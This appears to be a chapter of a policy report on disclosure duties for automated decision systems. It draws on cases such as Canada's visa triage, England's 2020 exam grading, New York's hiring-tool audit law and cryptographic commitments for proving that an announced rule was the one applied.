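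Neither quality helped applicants much. The assessment gave little detail about which facts the tree used or how the department defined complexity, and many of the supporting documents were not public. The tree was transparent to the department and its reviewers, who could look at it.

On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their results, bank balances, property and family ties, and advised each other to attach letters from employers. One person described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The refusal letter listed insufficient assets as a reason, although he had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Someone else wondered whether a US visa would speed things up. Das and colleagues note that such advice helps people with ordinary circumstances more than those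 with unusual ones, and may encourage some to misrepresent their situation.

The study by Das and colleagues cannot show how many applicants were confused, because people chose whether to post, and someone who understood her refusal had less reason to ask strangers about it. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but the groups of posts specifically about visitor visas made up only about 5 percent of them, or roughly 160.

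More importantly, officers, not the software, refused applicants, and they were not supposed to know its rules or see its analysis. Publishing the entire tree might have shown applicants whether a US visa affected how the software sorted them, and so perhaps how long they would wait, but it would not have explained the refused transit visa. To understand that refusal, the traveller needed the officer to say how much money would have been enough. A duty to disclose only the automated part of a procedure can therefore miss the part people are asking about.

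### Whether anyone reads disclosures

The applicants on Reddit were looking for information, but the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that most people who receive mandated disclosures are not. Their examples include loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy policies. For a disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps usually fails, most often one that depends on the reader. Many people lack the skill or background knowledge to use what they receive. Even those who have both are given too many disclosures to read them all.

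Ben-Shahar and Schneider think better drafting does not easily solve the problem, because a full account of a complicated matter is too long to read and a short one leaves out things that matter. They also think people generally want advice more than data. Legislators nevertheless keep adding disclosure duties, because these cost the state little and provoke less opposition than regulating what companies do.

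Their argument is strongest against notices that people receive before a decision, such as a paragraph about automated decisions in a privacy policy. It is weaker against a refusal letter, because an applicant who has just been refused has a reason to read it. But it is still a serious reason not to add a page to that letter, particularly since participants in the apartment experiments did worst when they were given the most information.

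The usual reply is that a disclosure can work even if most people never read it, as long as journalists, lawyers or advocates do. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite David Heald's point that openness has little effect without outside "receptors" able to process the information. They also describe Turkopticon, a tool that let people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk share what they knew about those who set the tasks, which the platform itself did not allow. The tool exposed task-setters who behaved badly. Campaigners helped Australians with mistaken welfare debts in a similar way.

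Intermediaries are much less help with a fault that affects only one person's file, unless that person can find and afford someone to read it. This help seems uneven in Stewart's cases. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest organisations had evidence about the system in all 85 of their finished cases. Outside the platform cases, people with private lawyers had it in only 17 out of 25. Intermediaries also need information to work from. The Canadian forums had many willing helpers, but the department had not given them the criteria. A designer who relies on intermediaries should therefore say who they are, give them access to the details, and pay for advice when people cannot afford it.

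### A test for a notice

Before a notice goes into use, the deployer or regulator can test it on people similar to those who will receive it, including weak readers and people reading in a second language. The tester should randomly assign each person to get the proposed notice, an equally long notice with no useful content, or no notice. With about 150 people in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60 to 75 percent.

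Everyone then works on the same real cases, with identifying details removed. The cases should reflect the purposes that the duty is supposed to serve. For the bank's original scorecard, which requires 70 points, the tasks might look like this:

| Task | Case | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | An applicant earns 28,000 euros, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. Would she get the loan if she earned 36,000? | No. She would have 60 points. |
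| Correct | Another applicant earns 28,000 euros and has lived at his address for three years. The bank's record shows one missed payment, but his statements show that he paid on time. | Dispute the missed payment. Without it, his total rises from 55 to 75. |
| Contest | A third applicant has the same income and time at her address and no missed payments. The bank gave her 5 points for the address and refused her with 65. | Challenge the sum. Three years at an address earn 15 points, so she has 75. |
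| Recognise a gap | Will the cut-off be the same next year? | The notice does not say. |

The last task is based on the finding that people invent what an explanation leaves out. A notice that scores well on the other tasks but badly on this one needs a plain statement of its limits.

Scores have to allow for guessing. If half the prediction cases end in approval and half in refusal, someone who guesses will get about half of them right. Where p is the share of correct answers, the adjusted score is

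2p − 1,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. By this measure, the participants who calculated outputs by hand scored about 0.55 on the decision tree's changed facts, but only 0.07 on the neural network's.

The contest task must include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, because a notice that makes everybody appeal is not informing them. A suitable score is

(share of wrong refusals challenged on the right ground) − (share of correct refusals challenged).

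If participants challenge 60 percent of the wrong refusals on the right ground and 20 percent of the correct ones, the score is 0.40. Someone who challenges everything, or nothing, cannot score above zero.

The testers should set the pass marks before they see any results, and report the scores of the weakest readers separately. If the proposed notice does no better than the empty one, the deployer should rewrite it, however much participants liked it. The testers should also consider letting a fourth group use the proposed notice with an adviser's help. If people succeed only with the adviser, the law should provide one.

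Once the notice is in use, the regulator should measure what share of wrong decisions people get reversed, because the success rate of appeals can be misleading. Suppose it checks 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and finds that 80 were wrong. Twelve of the 80 people affected had appealed, and nine had won. Three-quarters of the appeals succeeded, but the bank corrected only 11 percent of the wrong refusals. The regulator should then ask the other 68 people whether they read the notice, whether they saw the mistake, and why they did not appeal.

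## Use disclosure to find faults across many decisions, and check that it is true

Appeals correct wrong refusals one at a time, and only for people who notice something is wrong. If a bank wrongly refuses one group of applicants much more often than another, no applicant can see this from her own file, so someone has to count the decisions across both groups.

### A pattern that no refusal letter can reveal

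Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 800 people are creditworthy, meaning that they would repay a loan, and 200 are not. The bank's system makes these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved | 750 | 660 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 50 | 140 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 100 | 10 |
| Not creditworthy and refused | 100 | 190 |

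The system classifies 850 people in each group correctly, so the bank can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 85 percent for both. But it wrongly refuses 50 of the 800 creditworthy people in group A, or 6.25 percent, and 140 of the 800 in group B, or 17.5 percent. Nearly all its mistakes in group B are refusals of people who would repay, whereas most of its mistakes in group A are loans to people who will not.

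Every refusal letter sent to group B may still be accurate. The bank might tell an applicant that she lost 20 points because she had lived at her address for only a short time, and she could confirm this from the scorecard. She could not learn from the letter that the bank refuses reliable borrowers in her group nearly three times as often as those in the other group. Even a journalist who collected all the letters could not calculate the two rates, because the bank sends letters only to people it refuses and does not know which of them would have repaid.

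COMPAS, the system that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, had this kind of error pattern. Cofone and Strandburg point out that its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often counted against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, describe how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When people challenged the system, officials told them they could not see its input data. An explanation might have helped one family clear its name, but it would not have shown that the system flagged people with a migration background disproportionately.

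### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Pupils in England still needed grades, especially for A levels, the exams at 18 that largely decide university places. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a 319-page report by England's exams regulator, explains how this information was turned into final grades. For each school and subject, a statistical model predicted how many pupils would get each grade. The model started with the school's results from previous years and adjusted them if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had. The teachers' ranking then determined which pupils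 got which grades.

Suppose a school entered 20 pupils for history and the model predicted two A grades. If the teachers had given five pupils an A, the two they ranked highest would keep it, and the other three would get a B however good their work was. If nobody at the school had recently got the top grade, A*, the model might predict none, in which case even an outstanding pupil could not get one.

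The model gave more weight to teachers' grades in groups of fewer than about 15 pupils, because no statistical method can reliably predict the results of so few people. In 2019 about 18.5 percent of A-level entries came from groups of that size. Ofqual expected this exception to produce generous grades and considered marking larger groups down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so the exception helped their pupils more often.

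There was a good reason not to use the teachers' grades for everyone. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, and some schools were more optimistic than others.

Nearly 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Ofqual's summary more reassuringly reported that 96.4 percent were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. Both figures are true, but the second counts a fall from A to B as close agreement, and a pupil can lose her university place because of that fall.

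Ofqual published the method on results day, 13 August, according to its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Pupils protested, and four days later the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades after all, according to the official guidance page *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Each pupil received whichever of the two grades was higher.

Publishing the method was probably not the main cause of this reversal. Schools knew which grades they had submitted, so they could see on results day that many pupils had received lower ones. Those results would very likely have caused protests even if the method had been secret, but the government could then have treated the low grades as separate mistakes and told pupils to appeal. Once the method was public, people could see that a pupil's grade depended on the results of earlier pupils at her school. Critics attacked the rule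 itself because an appeal to correct a misapplied rule would not help a pupil whom the model had downgraded as intended. The method and the results came out on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects precisely. If the regulator had published the full method and each school's predicted grades some weeks earlier, schools could have found the problem before any pupil lost a university place.

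The case also shows that an error profile can miss a disadvantaged group. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data and found that its accuracy varied very little with a school's proportion of girls, poorer pupils or ethnic minorities. One of the larger effects was in history exams at 16. Where the share of white pupils eligible for free school meals was ten percentage points higher, the model overestimated the share of pupils reaching grade 4 by 1.6 points. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias. But comparisons by sex, ethnicity or poverty cannot reveal unfairness to pupils who are much stronger than those who attended their school before them. People could identify this group because the rule was published.

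### New York's law on hiring tools

England's regulator published its method voluntarily. Many deployers will not, and since July 2023 New York City has tried to compel disclosure. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have each tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

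In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. The search and a follow-up survey of employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

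The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one has to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance": an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool or considers itself exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

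An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to hide it. The city can fine the employer up to 1,500 dollars a day for failing to publish, but publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although people in the industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began. Wright and colleagues could not find out why, but the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

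### What the published audits are worth

By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. But it was often impossible to tell what a ratio meant for the employer that posted it, because the rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. A report may therefore contain little or no information about the employer that posted it.

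Sixteen percent of the reports used "test data" instead of real applicants' records. The city allows this when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditors had generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores can't show how the tool treats women or Black applicants, but they would probably produce ratios that make it look fair. Some employers or auditors had replaced last year's report with a new one at the same web address, so people could compare the two only if someone had saved the old one.

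In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere between

40 / (100 + 50) = 27 percent, if the tool rejected all 50, and

(40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 60 percent, if it advanced them all.

The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this rests on an extreme assumption. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

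Even a perfect New York audit would omit error rates, because the law requires only a count of how many people a tool selects. If the bank changed its system to approve 750 people from each group, the impact ratio would be 1. Yet the bank could be refusing 60 creditworthy people in group A and 200 in group B, while approving 10 people in group A and 150 in group B who will not repay.

### Who enforces the duty

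Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit because they usually have no way of knowing that there should be one, but New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the department that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

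Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full, including better training and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints, replying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, since under this law such evidence rarely appears unless somebody investigates.

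A better law would require every employer above a certain size to give the regulator, each year, either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no tool covered by the law. An employer that filed neither would clearly be in breach. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that the regulator keep all audits in one public collection, in a standard format, and that employers keep earlier audits available.

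### Whether a public register is complete

Governments can list their own systems in a public register, but the agencies that use them usually write the entries. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported in September on another review by the State Comptroller, this time of the city's own agencies. New York still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and depended on agencies to report them. The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools, but a growing list can still omit most of the tools that exist. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate these tools and take complaints from the public. By September it had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further.

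The number of entries is an equally poor guide to the completeness of the national registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. To judge how complete a register is, an auditor needs a second list of systems from a different source, such as government contracts. Suppose a register contains 60 systems, and a search of contracts finds 50, of which 20 are in the register. The register then covers 20 / 50, or 40 percent, of the systems found in the search. If it covers other systems equally well, the government uses about 60 / 0.4 = 150 in total. This estimate is rough, because systems that agencies build themselves do not appear in contracts and may be more or less likely to be registered, but it is much more informative than the number of entries. Even a complete register can contain little information about each system, as visa applicants to Canada discovered.

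### Trade secrets and gaming

Deployers commonly object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or teach people to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. An applicant who starts paying her bills on time because a scorecard rewards it is therefore not gaming. Neither is a woman who removes signs of her sex from a CV because the software wrongly marks women down.

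On this definition, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the criterion is a loose substitute for what the deployer wants to know, people can change the disclosed fact, the change is easy enough to be worth making, and it does not make them truly more eligible. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it requires only ten hours of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend, but hardly anyone without that devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years. The deployer should often replace a criterion like the ten-hour one instead of hiding it.

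Some information is an exception because disclosing it makes it less useful. Police may know that only members of a gang visit a certain building, which makes a visit excellent evidence of membership until the gang finds out and meets elsewhere. A fraud detection system may depend on similar facts, and its operator has a good case for keeping them from the public.

Society protects trade secrets partly so that companies can recover what they spend on innovation. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this reason does not apply when a public agency builds its own system, and is weak when an agency pays a company to design one, since the contract already covers the cost. It also does not help a company with an inaccurate system, because competitors would gain little by copying it. The reason is strongest for an accurate commercial product, such as a credit score that took years to develop.

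Cofone and Strandburg do not want deployers to decide for themselves whether these reasons apply. A bank bears the burden of disclosure but escapes much of the harm from wrong refusals, which falls on its applicants, so it will tend to prefer more secrecy than the public interest justifies. The first stage of their proposal would therefore require deployers of important systems to publish their error profile, their decisions by group and the method they used to calculate both. These figures expose neither trade secrets nor ways to game the system.

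If the figures looked suspicious, the law would presume that something was wrong, and the deployer would have to justify them or disclose more. The bank could hardly defend its figures for group B as caution, since it approves half of the people in group A who will not repay. It might answer that it has less information about group B and that collecting more would be expensive. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such costs can sometimes justify a disparity, but they think the public or a regulator should weigh them, not the bank. A deployer that makes many wrong approvals would also have trouble arguing for keeping its rules secret to prevent gaming, because gaming leads to more wrong approvals, which it already tolerates.

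This proposal is the most practical answer to the two objections, but New York's experience suggests that it would need a regulator who knows which organisations use such systems. The city's law resembles the first stage without the second, because an employer with a low ratio does not have to explain anything. Employers can also decide for themselves that they are exempt. Under the proposal, a missing error profile would count against a deployer, and the government could ban the deployer from using the system until it produced one. A deployer known to the regulator would then gain much less by hiding a bad result.

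Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they write that finding the same error profile for two groups is reason to conclude that a system is unbiased. The records used to identify mistakes may be biased. COMPAS's error rates, for instance, depend on who was arrested again, and police do not arrest all offenders equally often. The English exam model also passed its tests for the groups that its designers compared. A matching error profile gives regulators reason to investigate other systems first, but they should still take complaints about the system that has it.

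### Measuring mistakes about refused people

The figures for groups A and B require knowing who would have repaid, but the bank finds this out only for the people it lends to. It would see 100 defaults among the 850 people it approved in group A, or 11.8 percent, and 10 among the 670 in group B, or 1.5 percent. This difference suggests, but does not prove, that the bank demands more of group B, since even the riskiest applicants it approves from that group seem fairly safe. Group B might instead include more people with excellent finances, who would lower its average default rate even if the bank applied the same cut-off to everyone.

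Cofone and Strandburg mention several ways to estimate an error profile. The deployer can have experts review a sample of cases more thoroughly, check past decisions against later events, or use the data it used to test the model. But experts, like the model, can misjudge the borrowers a bank refuses. Later events are informative only if a refused borrower got a loan elsewhere, and those who did may be safer than those who could not. Test data usually come from past borrowers, so they leave out the people the bank has always refused.

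The most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of people whom the system would refuse and see how many repay. Let r be the number of refusals, s the share of the sample who repay, and a the number of approved borrowers who repay. Then

wrong-refusal rate = (r × s) / (r × s + a).

In group B, 140 of the 330 refused people would repay, so s should be about 0.42. The formula gives 140 / (140 + 660) = 17.5 percent, which is the true rate. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 33 people s could easily be wrong by 17 percentage points in either direction. With 330 people, from a bank with ten times as many applicants, the margin shrinks to about five points. The estimated wrong-refusal rate would then normally fall between 16 and 19 percent, which is accurate enough to distinguish group B from group A.

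More than half of these loans would fail, costing the bank money and harming the borrowers. The bank could limit the damage by making the loans small. It could instead lend only to people just below the cut-off, but then it would learn nothing about those further down. An employer can run the same test more cheaply by interviewing some randomly chosen applicants whom its software rejected. Judges cannot release dangerous defendants merely to check a prediction, and social workers cannot ignore warnings about children, so the error profiles of their tools will remain less certain.

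Where nobody can measure errors, Cofone and Strandburg would still require deployers to publish how their decisions break down by group. The bank approves 85 percent of group A and 67 percent of group B, and it can calculate these rates without knowing who would have repaid. The gap justifies demanding an explanation, but it is not evidence of mistakes, because groups can differ in their ability to repay. The deployer also has to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race except for home loans, so any figures for other loans would be based on estimates.

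### Confidential review and independent audit

Busuioc and colleagues warn that an organisation that explains its own system controls what outsiders see, and that nobody checks whether its account is true. They prefer direct disclosure of documents and data, which lawyers, academics and campaigners can examine. This is a good argument for releasing original records. But New York's audits were public too, and publishing them did not make randomly generated scores informative. Somebody has to compare what a deployer discloses with the system it actually uses.

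The deployer can show its rules privately to a regulator or judge instead of publishing everything. In a lawsuit, a court can issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts see a secret but forbids them to pass it on. EU law already sends disputes about trade secrets to an authority or a court. Cofone and Strandburg also describe restricted access for approved researchers, who may run only certain kinds of tests.

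A reviewer does not have to recalculate every decision. She can choose past cases at random, apply the disclosed rule to each and compare the results with the bank's. If the disclosed rule gives the wrong result in a share p of all cases, the chance that she finds at least one of them in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is about 95 percent. A reviewer who spent an afternoon checking 60 files against a published scorecard would therefore probably expose a bank that departed from its rule in one case out of twenty. She must pick the files herself from the complete list of decisions, because a dishonest bank would give her 60 files that match the scorecard.

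An independent auditor can do this work for a regulator that lacks the staff. But an auditor who depends on the deployer for next year's contract may not want to disappoint it, so the regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee it charges all deployers. The auditor also needs to understand both statistics and lending, and few people do. Wright and colleagues note that employers in New York mostly rent their tools, and that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's data or how the model works. New York's law places no duties on the supplier. A disclosure law should therefore require suppliers to give auditors this access.

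### Proving that the announced rule was the one applied

A deployer could still show the reviewer one rule and use another. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical defence against this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), based on a method from cryptography called a commitment. Before it decides any cases, the bank calculates

c = H(rule, k)

and publishes c. Here k is a long random number that the bank keeps secret, and H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work backwards from c to the rule, and the bank cannot in practice find a second rule that gives the same c. The random number matters because a competitor could otherwise calculate the string for millions of possible scorecards until one matched.

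If an applicant later disputes a refusal, the bank gives a reviewer the rule and k, and the reviewer calculates c again. If the bank had changed the points for a middle income from 25 to 24 in the meantime, the reviewer would get a completely different string. The court in Vienna had this sort of doubt about the credit agency that assessed CK. If the agency had made a commitment before the assessment, an authority could have checked which rule the agency had fixed.

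The bank can also use a zero-knowledge proof, another cryptographic method, to show the applicant without a reviewer that the committed rule gives 45 points for her record. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule. Such proofs take far more computing than a commitment. They are practical for a scorecard, but for a very large model a confidential reviewer will usually be cheaper.

Commitments are particularly useful where chance plays a part. New York's public schools assign places partly by lottery number, and according to Cofone and Strandburg, officials do not disclose the process to parents. The city could commit to its matching rule and a secret random number before families apply, then combine that number with the result of a later public draw. Officials could not choose a number to favour particular children, because they would commit to it before the draw. Parents could check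 their own child's lottery number without seeing anyone else's application.

The proof will succeed even if the bank has committed to a discriminatory rule or a credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, so the regulator still needs the error profile and the applicant her own record. The bank must also commit again whenever it changes the rule, and write on each refusal letter which version it used, so that a reviewer knows which string to check.

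## Decide whether disclosure should be temporary

A regulator can use disclosure to check a bank's rules and count its mistakes, but a woman refused by a complex model still may not learn why. A legislator might therefore require disclosure for now and let the duty lapse once deployers can explain each refusal reliably. This plan depends on three premises:

1. Explanation methods will become reliable.
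2. Disclosure protects people adequately until then.
3. Reliable explanations can replace disclosure.

### Whether the premises hold

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. Its researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

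Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan, which would reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. A bank could scan its language model this way and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant. For ordinary credit models, though, a reviewer can already confirm a counterfactual by rerunning the model. Some difficulties will remain however good the methods become. A bank will still be able to choose among several correct explanations, and if a model refuses identical files half the time, no fact about the applicant explains why it refused her.

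If Amodei is right, better methods will arrive between 2030 and 2035. A bank that refuses 20,000 people a year would refuse 100,000 to 200,000 between his forecast and then. If the bank used a scorecard and published it with the cut-off, these applicants could recalculate their scores without waiting for better methods. If it used hundreds of decision trees, publishing every setting would help hardly any of them. Disclosure therefore gives the least protection to the applicants who would have to rely on it until better methods arrive.

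Whether explanations can replace disclosure depends on what people use the disclosure for. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal or prepare a new application could use a good explanation instead of the published criteria and weights. But explanations could not replace published error rates, because an explanation of one refusal can't show that a bank wrongly refuses one group three times as often as another. A regulator also needs access to the system to find out whether the explanations are true. A legislator can reasonably make the publication of criteria and weights temporary, but not the publication of error rates or a reviewer's access to the system.

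### Disclose now and explain later

Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should require AI developers to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly. He thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because it was unclear what such a law should require.

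The same reasoning can support a temporary duty for decisions about individuals. If a law required SHAP values in every refusal letter, lenders would have to keep using that method even after a better one appeared, although researchers have manipulated its results. A disclosure duty would let lenders adopt better methods and give legislators evidence for a later rule.

But Amodei was writing about the developers of the most powerful models, and about dangers that nobody could yet specify. A wrongly refused loan is a familiar harm, and American lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit. Amodei himself mentions that lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage assessments, because the law requires them to be able to explain those decisions. Postponing explanations of credit refusals until the science matured would take away a protection that borrowers already have.

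Amodei has since moved on from the interim position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he calls for binding rules that would have independent testers examine the most powerful models and let the government block a dangerous release. His stated reason is that the risks have arrived, above all in cybersecurity, not that interpretability has matured. He would still have companies report safety incidents, so the new duties would add to disclosure. A review clause should therefore allow for risks that arrive before explanation methods are ready. A review limited to the readiness of those methods may miss evidence that disclosure is failing to protect people in the meantime.

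### Keep disclosure permanently

Busuioc and colleagues would reject the plan even if explanation methods worked perfectly, because an organisation that explained its own system would still control what outsiders learned about it.

Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, the bank resisted releasing raw information and said transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. No technical obstacle prevented the bank from releasing its records, but it preferred to give its own account of them. A lender that could explain its automated decisions perfectly would also prefer to give its own account.

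Permanent disclosure also keeps deployers informed about their own systems. Busuioc and colleagues quote the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced. When the auditors asked about one algorithm's quality, the responsible minister referred them to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues want public authorities to require suppliers to waive secrecy in their contracts, to buy models instead of leasing them, or to build their own. If an authority cannot secure transparency, they think it should seriously consider whether to use the system at all.

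These are good reasons to make some disclosure permanent, but they do not apply equally to every item. An auditor will always need the model and its records. The public may have little use for the settings of a complex model, and publishing a fraud detection rule can destroy its value. Busuioc and colleagues also accept that disclosure achieves nothing until a court, parliament or journalist uses it.

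### Do not deploy what nobody can explain

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took the strictest position in its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*. It said that deploying a system that could substantially affect someone's life was unacceptable unless the system could fully explain its decisions. *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, quotes the committee as insisting on this "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". Some witnesses had warned that such a rule would hold AI back in critical fields. Others feared that without it people could not contest decisions about them.

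One great advantage of the committee's rule over an interim duty is that nobody gets an unexplained refusal while the research continues. The rule also gives developers a reason to do the research. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers value explanations. Mortgage lending can be one of those industries because the law bars unexplained models. If legislators accepted disclosure instead, lenders would have less reason to pay for better explanations.

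The rule's weak point is its demand for a "full" explanation. No method fully explains a complex model, and loan officers can't fully explain their own judgment either. Taken literally, the rule would also ban a model that refuses fewer creditworthy people than the staff it replaces. A more workable version would bar deployers from using a model to refuse anyone unless they can give stable reasons that a reviewer has confirmed. The EU's Court of Justice implied something close to this when it held that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions.

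### Regulate the decision itself

Smith doubts that lack of information is the main problem. Governments automate decisions largely to save money. A British tool that sorts suspected sham marriages, for example, considerably reduced staff numbers and initial processing times. Explaining one of its results would not show whether the government should have adopted it. Responsibility for such systems is often spread over several agencies and companies, so even a person who discovers a mistake may not find anyone accountable for it. Many people do not know that they have rights, let alone that someone has infringed them.

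On this view, legislators should focus on what a system may do. They could forbid certain criteria, set a maximum rate of wrong refusals, or require an agency to consult citizens before it automates a service. Smith asks for public participation and monitoring in particular. Unlike disclosure or explanation, such rules would protect people who never read a notice.

But a regulator cannot enforce a maximum error rate without knowing the actual error rate. Substantive rules therefore reduce how much applicants need to know, but not how much regulators do. Smith does not dismiss transparency either. The danger is that legislators accept it as a substitute for substantive rules, because companies object less to publishing a notice than to changing a decision.

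### Other protections in the meantime

Human review is the most common alternative. If one in ten of the bank's 20,000 refused applicants asked for it and each review took 45 minutes, reviewers would need 1,500 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee. Colorado's statute makes an exception where review is commercially unreasonable, but a bank could hardly claim that for this amount of work. Review takes far longer in hiring, where a recruiter may have to compare the rejected candidate with hundreds of others.

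According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California does not require employers to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if they use the software only to assess whether candidates can do the job and it does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore have no way to appeal to a human.

Review fails when the reviewer simply follows the software, and a regulator can detect this from the results. If 8 percent of refusals are wrong, a reviewer who caught every mistake would have a 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 4,000, of upholding 100 randomly chosen refusals in a row. People who ask for review probably have better cases than average, which would make such a record even more suspicious.

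People can follow an interpretable model's decisions now, so with one there is no need to wait. Such a model may be somewhat less accurate and cannot handle free text, and Busuioc and colleagues note that building a good one takes considerable expertise. But for tables of ordinary facts, a legislator should ask for an interpretable model before accepting any interim arrangement.

Limits on how software is used protect people without telling them anything. Douglas would not let software alone make decisions that depend on predicting what people will choose to do, such as whether a student will drop out, a patient will take tuberculosis medicine or a borrower will repay a car loan. He argues that such predictions are unreliable and that using them treats people as if they could not act otherwise. His limit would rule out fully automated lending, so lenders would need many more staff and decisions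 would take much longer. Loan officers would still have to guess whether applicants will repay.

A bank could adopt a narrower limit, like the one in Canada's visa system, and let software approve applicants but not refuse them. The bank would save time on easy approvals but need staff for all other cases. The limit fails if officers refuse people without giving useful reasons, as happened to the traveller with a four-hour layover.

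### How the AI Act's start date moved

The EU recently tried to delay legal duties until technical tools were ready. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this contributed to the postponement of the AI Act's duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise explains that companies were supposed to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied to them.

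The Commission first proposed that the duties start only after it had issued a decision confirming that adequate support for compliance existed, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The duties would then have applied within six or twelve months, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

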